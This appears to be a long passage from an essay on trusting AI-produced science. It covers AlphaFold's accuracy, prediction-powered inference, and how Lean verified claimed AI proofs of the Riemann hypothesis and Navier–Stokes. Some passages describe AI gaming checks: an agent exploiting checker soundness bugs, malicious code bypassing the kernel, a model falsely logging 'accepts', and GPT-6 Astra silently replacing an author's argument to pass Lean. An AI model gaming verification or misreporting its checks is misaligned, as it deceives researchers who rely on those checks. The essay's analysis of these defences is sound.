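These figures let a user look up the record for residues like the ones she cares about, which is much more useful than a single average. In the sample, 86% of residues scored above 90, and weighting each band's error rate by how common the band was gives an overall rate of about 13% off by more than 2 Å. Across all human proteins, only 36% of residues score above 90 and 42% score below 70, so the same band rates give an overall rate of around 40%. Applying the 13% to human proteins in general would therefore be badly wrong. The 40% is itself rough, since the sample had few residues in the lower bands and many low-scoring stretches belong to proteins with no fixed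 shape to predict. Still, the example shows that a confidence score can make a record useful even when the sample behind it is skewed.

The deposited structures used to judge AlphaFold also had to be checked, because each is a model that somebody fitted to experimental data. Some scientists had suggested that AlphaFold might be closer to the truth where the data are unclear. Terwilliger and colleagues used the X-ray data for 102 of the structures to compute maps of where the electrons were, without using the deposited models. The deposited models had an average correlation of 0.86 with these maps, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions. So for crystals, most of the disagreement was due to errors in AlphaFold's predictions. The comparison can favor AlphaFold for structures measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, which examines proteins in solution. Kovalevskiy and colleagues cite a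 study of 904 human proteins in which AlphaFold's model was significantly better on a measure of quality in 30% of cases and the experimental models were better in 2%.

The small details matter most to anyone designing a drug. Among residues with moderate to high confidence, Terwilliger and colleagues found that 20% of side chains (the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone) were in a different position from the deposited model, and that 7% clearly contradicted the X-ray data. The rate was also 7% among the 733 residues that the original publications had discussed by name, so clear errors were just as common in the places that biologists care about. If a design needs five side chains to be right and each has an independent 7% chance of being wrong, there is about a 30% chance that at least one is wrong.

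Some failures follow a pattern that users can learn. AlphaFold2 doesn't take into account the small molecules that bind to a protein, the chemical groups that cells attach to it, or its surroundings. Google DeepMind's reviewers also list the effects of single mutations and the binding of antibodies to their targets as areas that need improvement. According to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, no entrant in the 2024 contest got the overall fold wrong for any single-protein target, but entrants still had trouble with truncated sequences, irregular stretches and proteins that change shape when they meet another molecule. Scientists can often tell in advance where AlphaFold will fail because they have tested it against experiments for years, and they didn't have to understand the network to learn this. Duede argued that such foresight is seldom possible with an opaque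 model.

There is also a little evidence of AlphaFold's accuracy on proteins whose structures nobody has measured. Chemists can link amino acids that lie close together inside a living cell and then identify the linked pairs. A predicted shape that puts a linked pair far apart is probably wrong. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that, for proteins without a measured structure, AlphaFold's high-confidence models were consistent with 92% of such links within a single chain, compared with 89% to 99% for measured structures. This is a coarse test, since a shape can satisfy the links and still have its side chains wrong, but it covers proteins outside the track record, which are the ones people want to know about.

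The agents in the school-hours paper have no track record comparable to AlphaFold's. AlphaFold does one well-defined task, for which biologists had about 170,000 measured structures by 2020 and a regular test that its developers don't control.

### Do untested predictions count as knowledge?

AlphaFold's database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, and nobody will ever test most of them. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* identifies three conflicting claims: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; an unconfirmed prediction counts as scientific knowledge only if a known theory, law or mechanism supports it; and scientific knowledge can't be *strongly opaque*, meaning it can't depend on a principle that humans have no way of discovering.

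Each claim has some support. Biologists build on structures from the database, as they do with things that science knows. On the other side, the paper compares a good track record with a lottery. Someone who holds one ticket in a million knows the odds but doesn't know that her ticket will lose, and someone who knows how often AlphaFold is right doesn't know from that alone that it is right about this protein. By contrast, we do know that Halley's comet will return in 2061, because astronomers have a theory that predicts it. A "science guru" with an excellent record of forecasting Nobel-worthy discoveries wouldn't get the prizes for them. As for strong opacity, if a black box full of information fell from the sky, it would be absurd to call its contents scientific knowledge while nobody could access them.

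The paper accepts strongly opaque knowledge, so it can allow that AlphaFold's predictions follow from a principle of protein folding that is known to science although no human can decode it. But nobody has shown that the network contains such a principle. It might instead contain a huge number of useful regularities that don't together form a principle, in which case the second claim would still disqualify its predictions.

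I would question the second claim instead — or at least the comparison that supports it.

A lottery ticket's number has no connection with the draw, so its holder has only the odds to go on. AlphaFold's prediction depends on the sequence of the particular protein and comes with a tested confidence score for each part. This gives its user much more to go on than a lottery player has, though it may or may not be enough for knowledge. The paper also objects that computational reliabilism can't justify trusting predictions of structures that nobody has measured, because there is nothing to validate them against. The blind contests partly answer this objection, since entrants predicted the structures without knowing them, but they don't answer it for proteins that no laboratory can measure.

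A biologist can make a sensible choice about using a predicted structure without deciding whether it counts as knowledge. She needs to estimate how likely the structure is to be wrong in ways that matter to her, and to ask whether anything later in the project would reveal the mistake. In drug discovery, laboratories test the molecules they eventually select, so a wrong structure will often cost money without leading to a false published claim. But if she publishes a conclusion that rests on the predicted structure alone, no later step would catch a mistake before it reaches her readers.

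### Correcting an average with a small sample

Many research questions are about averages, and for these a team can measure how much the AI's errors shift the average and subtract that amount. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this when a researcher has trusted labels for a few cases and only a model's predictions for many more. Survey statisticians had used similar corrections for decades, and the paper extends them to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

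Suppose the school-hours team wants to know in what share of crashes the teenage driver was travelling to or from school. It has 20,200 police reports. The student picks 200 at random and labels them himself, and an agent labels all of them. Write f(X) for the agent's answer about report X, Y for the student's, n for the 200 reports with both answers, and N for the other 20,000. The estimate is

θ̂ = (average of f(X) over the N reports) − (average of f(X) − Y over the n reports).

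The subtracted part is called the *rectifier*. Say the agent answers "yes" for 54% of the 20,000 reports. In the student's sample, it wrongly answered "yes" nine times and "no" once, so it overstated the share by 8 in 200, or 4 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 54% − 4% = 50%.

Its uncertainty has two sources, the small sample behind the correction and the larger one behind the average prediction:

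standard error = √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N).

Yes-or-no answers that split about evenly have a variance of about 0.25, which holds here for both the agent's answers and the true ones. The differences between the agent and the student have a variance of only about 0.05, because the two disagreed in just 10 cases out of 200. The standard error is therefore

√(0.05/200 + 0.25/20,000) ≈ 0.016.

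The standard error from the student's labels alone would be √(0.25/200) ≈ 0.035, more than twice as large. He would have to label about 950 reports himself to match the precision of the combined estimate, whose 95% interval runs from about 47% to 53%. If the team had treated the agent's 20,000 answers as data, it would have reported an interval from 53.3% to 54.7%, which is much narrower but doesn't account for the agent's mistakes.

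Because of the correction, an inaccurate agent makes the interval less precise but not misleading. On average, the first part of the estimate equals the average prediction, and the rectifier equals the average prediction minus the true average. Subtracting the rectifier from the first part therefore leaves the true average, whatever the predictions were. Suppose the agent answered "yes" to every report. The first part would be 100%, the rectifier would be the share of the student's reports whose true answer was "no", and the result would be exactly the share of "yes" answers in his own labels.

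But using the agent's predictions can make the estimate less precise than ignoring them. If the agent tossed a coin for each report, the variance of the differences would be about 0.5 and the standard error about 0.05, larger than with the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the predictions a weight chosen from the data, from zero, which uses only the labels, to one, which applies the full correction.

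Angelopoulos and colleagues tried their method on AlphaFold. Earlier researchers had asked whether the chemical changes that cells make to finished proteins occur more often in regions without a fixed shape, and had used AlphaFold's predictions to identify those regions. Treating the predictions as data gave an interval that was far too narrow and an association that was too strong. With the correction, 316 trusted labels were enough to establish that the association existed, compared with 799 without the predictions. The size of the reduction varies with the quality of the model. In a study of income and health insurance, the method needed 5,569 labels instead of 6,653, only about a sixth fewer.

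The method still requires the student's 200 reports to come from the same population as the rest, so he can't take them all from the county nearest the university. Angelopoulos and colleagues can adjust for some differences, such as a known change in the mix of cases, but not for arbitrary ones. The student's labels must also be right, and he should write them down before he sees the agent's. The model must not have learned from those labels, and if it is a language model, he also shouldn't use the same 200 reports to improve its instructions. When labels are too scarce to set some aside for training, researchers can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which uses the labelled data both to train the model and to correct it. *PERRY* (2025) uses auxiliary data for a different problem, constructing confidence intervals for the evaluation of a policy.

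The usual formula can understate the uncertainty when mistakes are rare. If the agent and the student had agreed on all 200 reports, the estimated variance of their differences would be zero, and the formula would give a standard error of 0.0035. But by the rule of three, the agent could still be wrong on up to 1.5% of the reports. The formula works only when the sample is large enough to show the errors, and the paper provides more cautious versions for when it isn't.

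The team can't use any version of the method to find out which reports the agent got wrong. The method also can't help with the join between crash records and school dates, because the join is one piece of code that is either right or wrong, not an average over thousands of similar cases.

### Instruments that learn

The 200 labels calibrate the agent roughly as known weights calibrate a kitchen scale. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, explains why calibration is harder when the instrument has learned its task from data. The makers of a traditional instrument fix the relation between what it detects and what it reports, and justify it by physics. Users can then describe its uncertainty as noise, bias or limited resolution. Training data and modelling choices help determine what a learned instrument measures. Two systems trained on different data may measure the same quantity in systematically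 different ways, and the scientists who use them often haven't seen the data or been told where the systems fail.

Prediction-powered inference solves part of this problem. The student doesn't need to know where the agent's bias came from, because he measures its size on his own reports. He also doesn't need a track record, such as 60 clean checks, which would apply only to the model that was checked. When the company replaces the model, he can run the new one on the same reports and compute a new correction from the labels he already has, as long as the new model hasn't been trained on them.

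Žliobaitė's more basic worry remains, which is that uncertainty about a learned instrument extends to what counts as a measurement of the quantity at all. Does a teenager who leaves school and drives to a part-time job count as travelling from school? The agent picked up some way of classifying such trips in training, perhaps an inconsistent one, and the correction replaces it with the student's. If he never wrote down a rule, or borrowed the agent's, the interval will be as narrow as before, but the team won't be able to say exactly what it has measured.

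## Can a result be checked without knowing how it was found?

Suppose an agent reports that 8051 isn't a prime number because it equals 83 × 97. A student can confirm this by multiplying 83 by 97, even if he has never checked any of the agent's earlier arithmetic. It makes no difference whether the agent found the factors by a clever method, by luck or by guessing a million times. Computer scientists call such a pair of factors a *certificate*, meaning evidence that anyone can check by a fixed procedure without knowing where it came from.

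### Finding is harder than checking

Someone who tries to factor 8051 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and the other primes in order reaches 83 on the 23rd attempt, while checking the answer takes one multiplication. The gap is much wider for larger numbers. Nobody knows how to factor certain 600-digit numbers with today's computers, but if someone produced the factors, a phone could multiply them instantly.

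Claims that something *doesn't* exist often need longer certificates. The number 8053 is prime, and no pair of factors can show that. A sceptic can divide it by all 24 primes up to 89 and find a remainder every time. (There's no need to go further, because two factors above 89 would multiply to more than 8053.)

Some negative claims still have short certificates. Suppose a laboratory has 10 hours of microscope time and 8 hours of a technician's time. Experiment A takes 2 microscope hours and 1 technician hour, and experiment B takes 1 microscope hour and 2 technician hours. An agent claims that the laboratory can do at most six experiments. Its plan of four A and two B uses exactly the available time, so six is possible. Seven is impossible because each experiment uses 3 hours in total, so seven would need 21 hours, and only 18 are available.

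That last sentence is a short proof that covers every possible plan. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases, so it can certify claims that no amount of calculation could settle. But an ordinary published proof leaves out steps that its author considers obvious, and only an expert can fill them in. To get a certificate that anyone can check, somebody has to write out every step.

### What a proof assistant does

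A *proof assistant* is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, which Microsoft began developing in the early 2010s, is the one involved in most recent cases. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) introduce the software through the idea of certificates, where a small trusted program checks proofs from sources that nobody has to trust.

An author begins with a *formal statement*, which has one exact meaning. One example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems for Lean, defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r. The formal statement therefore means that for all whole numbers m and n, if m = a + a for some a, and n = b + b for some b, then m + n = c + c for some c.

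The author then needs a *proof term*, which for this statement is a kind of recipe. Given a and b, it must produce a suitable c and justify the equation. The obvious choice is c = a + b, and the equation becomes

(a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b),

which follows from the rules for reordering a sum.

The *kernel*, a small part of Lean, checks that a rule of logic permits each step of the proof term. It checks that the recipe works whatever a and b are, without trying out numbers. An author who chose c = a × b instead would have to justify (a + a) + (b + b) = ab + ab. That is false when a and b are both 1, since the left side is 4 and the right side is 2, so no series of permitted steps leads to it.

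People and AI systems rarely write proof terms directly. They write shorter commands, and Lean turns these into a proof term using code much larger than the kernel. A mistake in that code won't necessarily make Lean accept an invalid proof, because the kernel still checks the term.

Proofs in Lean ultimately rest on its built-in rules and three standard *axioms*, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets an author pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and the third lets an author group related objects and treat them as equal. An author can also add axioms or write "sorry" in place of a proof. According to Lean's reference manual, the software turns such gaps into axioms too, so a user can find both added axioms and gaps by listing the axioms that a theorem depends on.

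### Why the author doesn't have to be honest

A kernel is *sound* if it accepts only statements that follow from the axioms. The argument that a dishonest author can't get a false statement past a sound kernel is short:

1. The axioms are true.
2. Each rule of logic, applied to true statements, gives a true statement.
3. The kernel accepts a statement only if it is an axiom or follows by a rule from statements already accepted.
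4. So there can't be a first false statement among those it accepts. It would have to come by a rule from earlier statements, which were all true.

A proof's author chooses which steps to try but can't change the rules. An AI system can therefore submit a million proofs of a false statement, and none will pass. With statistical tests, repeated attempts can get a false result through. If a statistician tries 100 analyses of an effect that doesn't exist, about five will pass a test at the usual 5% level, and he could report one of those.

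A real kernel is a program, however, and may have bugs that make it unsound. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and notes that Lean had a soundness bug and could well have more. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people wondered whether an AI agent that couldn't prove a theorem might look for such a bug and exploit it. Breitner hadn't seen an agent try this without being asked.

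### Kepler and Fermat

The Kepler conjecture shows what happens when a proof is too large for referees to check and has no formal version. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. It included roughly 100,000 calculations of the same general type as the laboratory's timetable, though much larger.

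The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof anyway. Hales led a project from 2003 to 2014 to write a formal proof.

The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had tried to follow how his programs reached their results. The formal proof made that unnecessary, because a kernel checked the argument from the axioms up. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. His examples include the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem.

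Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, after he and Richard Taylor had repaired a gap in the first version, and mathematicians accepted it. But the proof relies on a large body of earlier work. Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* reported in 2019 that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard believed "no human, alive or dead, knows all the details". Like the members of the school-hours team, each mathematician relied on other people for parts they hadn't checked. Claude's formal proof of September 2026 gave mathematicians a certificate that doesn't depend on this chain of experts.

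For a long time, the main obstacle was the effort of writing such proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how volunteers, including software engineers working in spare hours at the weekend, slowly formalised the prime number theorem, which says how primes thin out among larger numbers. Experts had long accepted that theorem, as they had Wiles's. In November 2026, mathematicians had to judge a formal proof of a famous open problem, and no ordinary proof came with it.

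### Seventeen million lines about the zeta function

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function ζ(s), which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1. A complex number has a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be.

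On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found in about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that they started from an argument Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step of that argument relies on calculus and fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge found a chain of transformations to replace it, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge is quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* as saying that he guided them to the right situation and that Claude then far outpaced him.

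He released Lean code and a four-page note but no readable proof. A machine-written draft had run to more than 250,000 pages. He admitted that he wasn't an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". People couldn't have accepted the result if they had needed to rely on his understanding of the argument.

The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. But the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. The communities used the four criteria from the Xena post, published nine days before: the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

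### What each check excludes

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. This rules out missing files and code that Lean can't process, but not much else, since a file full of gaps can also compile. Dozens of other people compiled the library and got the same exported proof, so the result didn't depend on one person's computer. Enter.co reports that a rebuild on a machine without a network connection reproduced the export byte for byte.

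A proof with no missing files could still assume what it claims to prove. For example, an author could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Sutherland listed the axioms behind the five main theorems and found only the three standard ones, which rules out extra axioms and gaps marked with "sorry".

The theorem might also have the right name but say something else. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had written before there was any proof to fit it to. In words, it says that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s isn't −2, −4, −6 or a later number in that series, and s isn't 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so the definition leaves that point out.)

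To check that Alpöge had proved this statement, the community wrote a short *challenge* file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two separate tools, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that the statement in this file matches his theorem, so he had not proved a weaker statement under the same name.

An author could try to get around this comparison by altering the library. If someone changed Mathlib's definition of the zeta function on their own computer, the theorem's wording would stay the same but its meaning would change. Sutherland therefore compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files, and 378 files that Mathlib depends on, with the official copies and found them identical.

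Compilation carries a different risk, because Lean is also a general programming language and its files can contain programs that run during it. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), instructions for checking another Lean proof, warned that malicious code anywhere in the sources could spoil the verification. Such code could, for example, add a theorem to the compiled files without sending its proof to the kernel. Sutherland had the kernel recheck the contents of every compiled file, and it rejected nothing. This *replay* rules out theorems that skipped the kernel the first time.

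The communities also exported the proof as *inert* data, a file of about 62 gigabytes in which nothing can run. The checkers read only this file, so malicious code in the sources could not interfere with them. Comparator works similarly. According to Lean's manual, it builds the proof inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment, and examines the export outside it.

These precautions were fairly new. In December 2025, one member of the Lean community (2025) recalled how quickly people had found ways to cheat a proposed system for verified proofs. Others wanted to test comparator thoroughly before anyone needed it. The need arose eleven months later, for the best-known open problem in mathematics.

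### Which checkers have a soundness proof?

The kernel could have a bug that the proof exploits, whether or not anyone intended this. The usual protection is to run the proof through other checkers that different people wrote, often in other programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that this is less circular than it sounds, because a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another. The checkers also apply fixed rules to every step rather than predicting plausible text as Claude does.

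Checkers that follow the same rules could all accept a false statement if Lean's logic itself had a flaw. Ruling this out requires a proof that a checker never accepts a false statement. Breitner first tried to write a *verifying* checker, which would justify each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, but it was too slow for practical use. He later wrote con-leche, a *verified* checker. The proof that it is correct covers the whole program, so the program doesn't have to justify every step each time it runs.

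Press reports disagree about which checkers have such a proof. Enter.co names nanoda and con-leche, while Mint (2026) names con-leche and con-ron. The joint statement supports Mint, and Breitner lists nanoda among the ordinary external checkers. He also mentions lean4lean, whose author has been working for years to verify it. In early December there were rumours that an AI had finished that work, but nobody had published it.

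| Checker | Result for the Riemann proof | Soundness proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | accepted every compiled file in the replay | none |
| nanoda | accepted the full export in 28 minutes | none |
| lean4lean | accepted every compiled file | unpublished |
| con-leche | accepted the full export in just over 3 minutes | yes |
| con-ron | accepted the export, according to the joint statement | yes |

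Some of these results took more than one attempt. Five files reached lean4lean's limit on the number of steps and passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean *declined* the proof, meaning they neither accepted nor rejected it, because they couldn't handle one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche then accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (the definitions and theorems in the export).

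The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report by the Russian site iXBT, says that Sutherland's own run of the kernel on the full export was still in progress on 22 November. Someone else may have finished such a run earlier, or the statement may refer to the replay. The discrepancy matters little for the conclusion, because the kernel had already accepted every file separately and two other checkers had accepted the whole export.

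Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a version of Claude that operates a computer, so Claude seemed to be checking its own work. He published the files so that readers don't have to rely on his log, where an AI biased toward passing the proof could have written "accepts" without running anything. He also published *hashes*, short fingerprints that show whether a copy of the files is exact. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes a few minutes on a large computer. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

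### What still has to be trusted

Even if every checker of the proof worked perfectly, the Riemann hypothesis would still be open if Mathlib's zeta function weren't the one mathematicians mean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* overlooks this when it claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time.

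The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is unlikely to contain a mistake, because specialists in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully and other theorems in Mathlib use the same zeta function. Sutherland also tried to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, Head Topics reports. If the definition were wrong, such derivations would probably fail. Fermat's Last Theorem is much easier to check because its statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. A reader can learn in an afternoon to check that the formal version matches the theorem. To do the same for the Riemann hypothesis, the reader would have to follow how Mathlib defines the zeta function for all complex numbers.

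People also have to trust the logic. The soundness proofs of con-leche and con-ron are relative to set theory, so they show that the checkers are right provided that set theory contains no contradiction, an assumption behind nearly all of modern mathematics. A program also had to check the soundness proofs, and a bug in that program could have let a mistake through. Even then, a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would pass only if con-leche also had a mistake that let a false step through and nanoda accepted the same step.

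The program that exported the proof is easier to overlook. The checkers that read the export can only check what it contains, so if the exporter garbled a definition in both the challenge and the proof, they would match two garbled statements. But the replay and lean4lean used the compiled files, not the export, so they would still have tested the original proof.

Computer hardware can fail too, though this is probably the smallest concern for the Riemann proof. A faulty chip might turn a rejection into an acceptance, but it is hard to see how this could happen on many different machines at once, and always in the proof's favour.

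None of these remaining assumptions is about Claude, so nobody has to know whether it is honest, how often its proofs are right, or how it came up with the chain of transformations. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). But the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards the prize, so the listing didn't mean the institute doubted the proof.

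Checks like these protect only the results that go through them. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and according to the Xena post, about 45% of them came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. For many of the papers with Lean code, nobody had yet run the recommended tests systematically. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have proved something in Lean, treats "does it compile?" and "is the proof being checked?" as separate questions.

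### Which results have certificates?

Certificates are unusually common in mathematics. A formal proof can certify any theorem that someone manages to prove, and a single example can refute a claim that no such example exists. Programs can have certificates too, if someone writes down exactly what the program should do. The student could write a rule that assigns crashes before the day a school changed its hours to the old hours, and crashes on or after that day to the new ones. An agent could then write the joining code and a formal proof that the code follows this rule for every possible record, including those from counties that changed their hours mid-year. To know that the code follows the rule, he would need to read only the rule and the result of the check, instead of all 6,000 lines.

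The statistician can certify part of his work more easily. If he uses ordinary linear regression, the software looks for the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. To confirm that it found them, he multiplies each record's error by its value for one explanatory variable, checks that the products add up to zero, and repeats this for the other variables. If every total is zero, no other coefficients fit the data better, whichever program or agent produced these. But this check doesn't show that he chose the right comparison counties or that a linear model suits the problem.

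The 9% figure can't have a certificate, because it is a claim about what happens on roads. A proof could show that the number follows from the records and the model, but not that the police recorded the crashes correctly or that nothing else changed when the schools did. A predicted protein structure can't have a certificate either. A laboratory can check it by measuring the protein, without knowing how AlphaFold arrived at the prediction, but the measurement takes far more work than a multiplication and can contain errors.

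Within a single task, some claims may have certificates while others have none. The first agent can show that a relevant paper exists by producing it, and the epidemiologist can confirm this by reading the paper. The agent's other claim is that none of the 1,340 abstracts it rejected are relevant. This is more like the claim that 8053 is prime, except that there is no short list of divisions to try, so she would have to read every rejected abstract.

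## Does a passed check show that the claim itself is right?

Suppose the student gets a formal proof that his joining code follows his rule for assigning crashes to the old or the new school hours. He then learns that the dates in his table are the days school boards voted to change their hours, often months before the change. The proof is still valid, but the rule sorts crashes by the date of the vote, and the paper is about when pupils actually started school later.

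### Claim, artefact and verdict

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes three things in every check. The *claim* is what the researchers assert. The *artefact* is what the tool checks or runs, such as a formal statement, a script or a simulation model. The *verdict* is what the tool reports, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05".

A check can therefore mislead in two ways. The verdict may be wrong about the artefact, perhaps because the tool has a bug, or the artefact may not match the claim. A good tool prevents the first error but can't prevent the second, because it receives only the artefact.

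*Fidelity* is the match between claim and artefact. Eigner and colleagues call an artefact *statement-faithful* if it establishes the claim with the same objects, assumptions and conclusion, including every number. It must also keep "for every" and "there is" in the same order, because "every county has had a year without a fatal crash" can be true when "there was a year in which no county had a fatal crash" is false. Everything the claim mentions must exist and be well defined.

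An artefact is *argument-faithful* if it also follows the authors' route to the conclusion, such as their proof or analysis plan. Checking whether a theorem is true requires only statement fidelity, but checking whether a written proof of it is right requires argument fidelity as well.

### OpenAI's two proofs of one theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to these equations, reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that the company's agents had proved that it could, if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6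 Astra, an OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean.

OpenAI also published a 166-page written proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed it was technically correct but found it very hard to read. The Lean version was therefore an important reason to take the written proof seriously.

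A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two versions differ. One of their examples is Lemma 8.6, a small step in the written proof. The lemma takes a function F of two variables that repeats in both directions, like a wallpaper pattern. It constructs another function φ whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F, and limits how large the derivatives of φ can be. To bound the derivatives of φ up to order m, the written proof requires a bound on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires one up to order m + 5.

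The difference comes from how each version adds up an infinite series. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the heights of the waves shrink at least as fast as |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. To get φ, one divides each wave by a number that can be as small as about 1/|k|, which costs one power of |k|. Taking m derivatives of φ costs another m powers. The remaining size of each wave is at most about

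|k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾ × |k| × |k|ᵐ = |k|⁻³.

In two dimensions, the number of waves with a frequency of about r grows in proportion to r. Each contributes about r⁻³, so together they contribute about r × r⁻³ = r⁻², which has a finite sum over all r. The Lean proof uses a series whose terms shrink like |k|⁻⁴, so it needs one more derivative of F.

The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more about F. That didn't invalidate the formal proof, since F has derivatives of every order and Lean accepted the final theorem. But the Lean lemma doesn't prove the paper's lemma.

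In another example, the Lean version differs from the written proof in both its statement and its argument. The written proof limits the effect of pressure using one measure of the fluid's velocity. The corresponding Lean theorem also needs a measure of how sharply the velocity varies, and its proof relies on different inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues explain that one can't simply recover the written bound from the Lean one.

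They argue that Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the written proof is right, so referees should scrutinize it as they would any other proof. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The formal theorem is unaffected, because Lean checked it against the axioms and not against the 166 pages.

Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The article also reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does accurately reflect a solution to the problem.

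If there are two proofs, it may be unfair to call the Lean version a mistranslation. OpenAI's collection of Lean code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, is described as formalising the *results* in the papers, and a different proof of the same theorem would fit that description. But the announcement offered "a writeup of the proof and a formalization in Lean", which many readers would take to mean two versions of one argument. Anyone who took the Lean code as confirmation of the written argument was assuming that the two matched, which nobody had established.

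### How a wrong proof can lead to a passed check

Bastounis and colleagues show the problem more simply with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, in which they factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that neither factor is negative. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but this product equals −1, so the factorisation is wrong. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument as a Lean proof. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the result. A student who had submitted the wrong proof might have concluded that it was right.

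This probably happens because such systems write a formal proof, run Lean, and revise the proof until Lean accepts it. Lean doesn't check whether the proof keeps the author's reasoning. If that reasoning is wrong, the AI can pass only by replacing it.

Statements can also change in translation, particularly when an AI translates a whole book. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues quote several objections from Lean users. Meta's researchers had counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but one user couldn't find any without a fatal error. The project had checked the translations for fidelity, mainly using other AI systems. The objections concern particular books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26, but they show that a large number of accepted declarations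 can be weak evidence of how well the books were translated.

### Why no program can always recognise a faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can both translate every mathematical text faithfully and always determine when it should refuse. Their proof starts from definitions that don't define anything.

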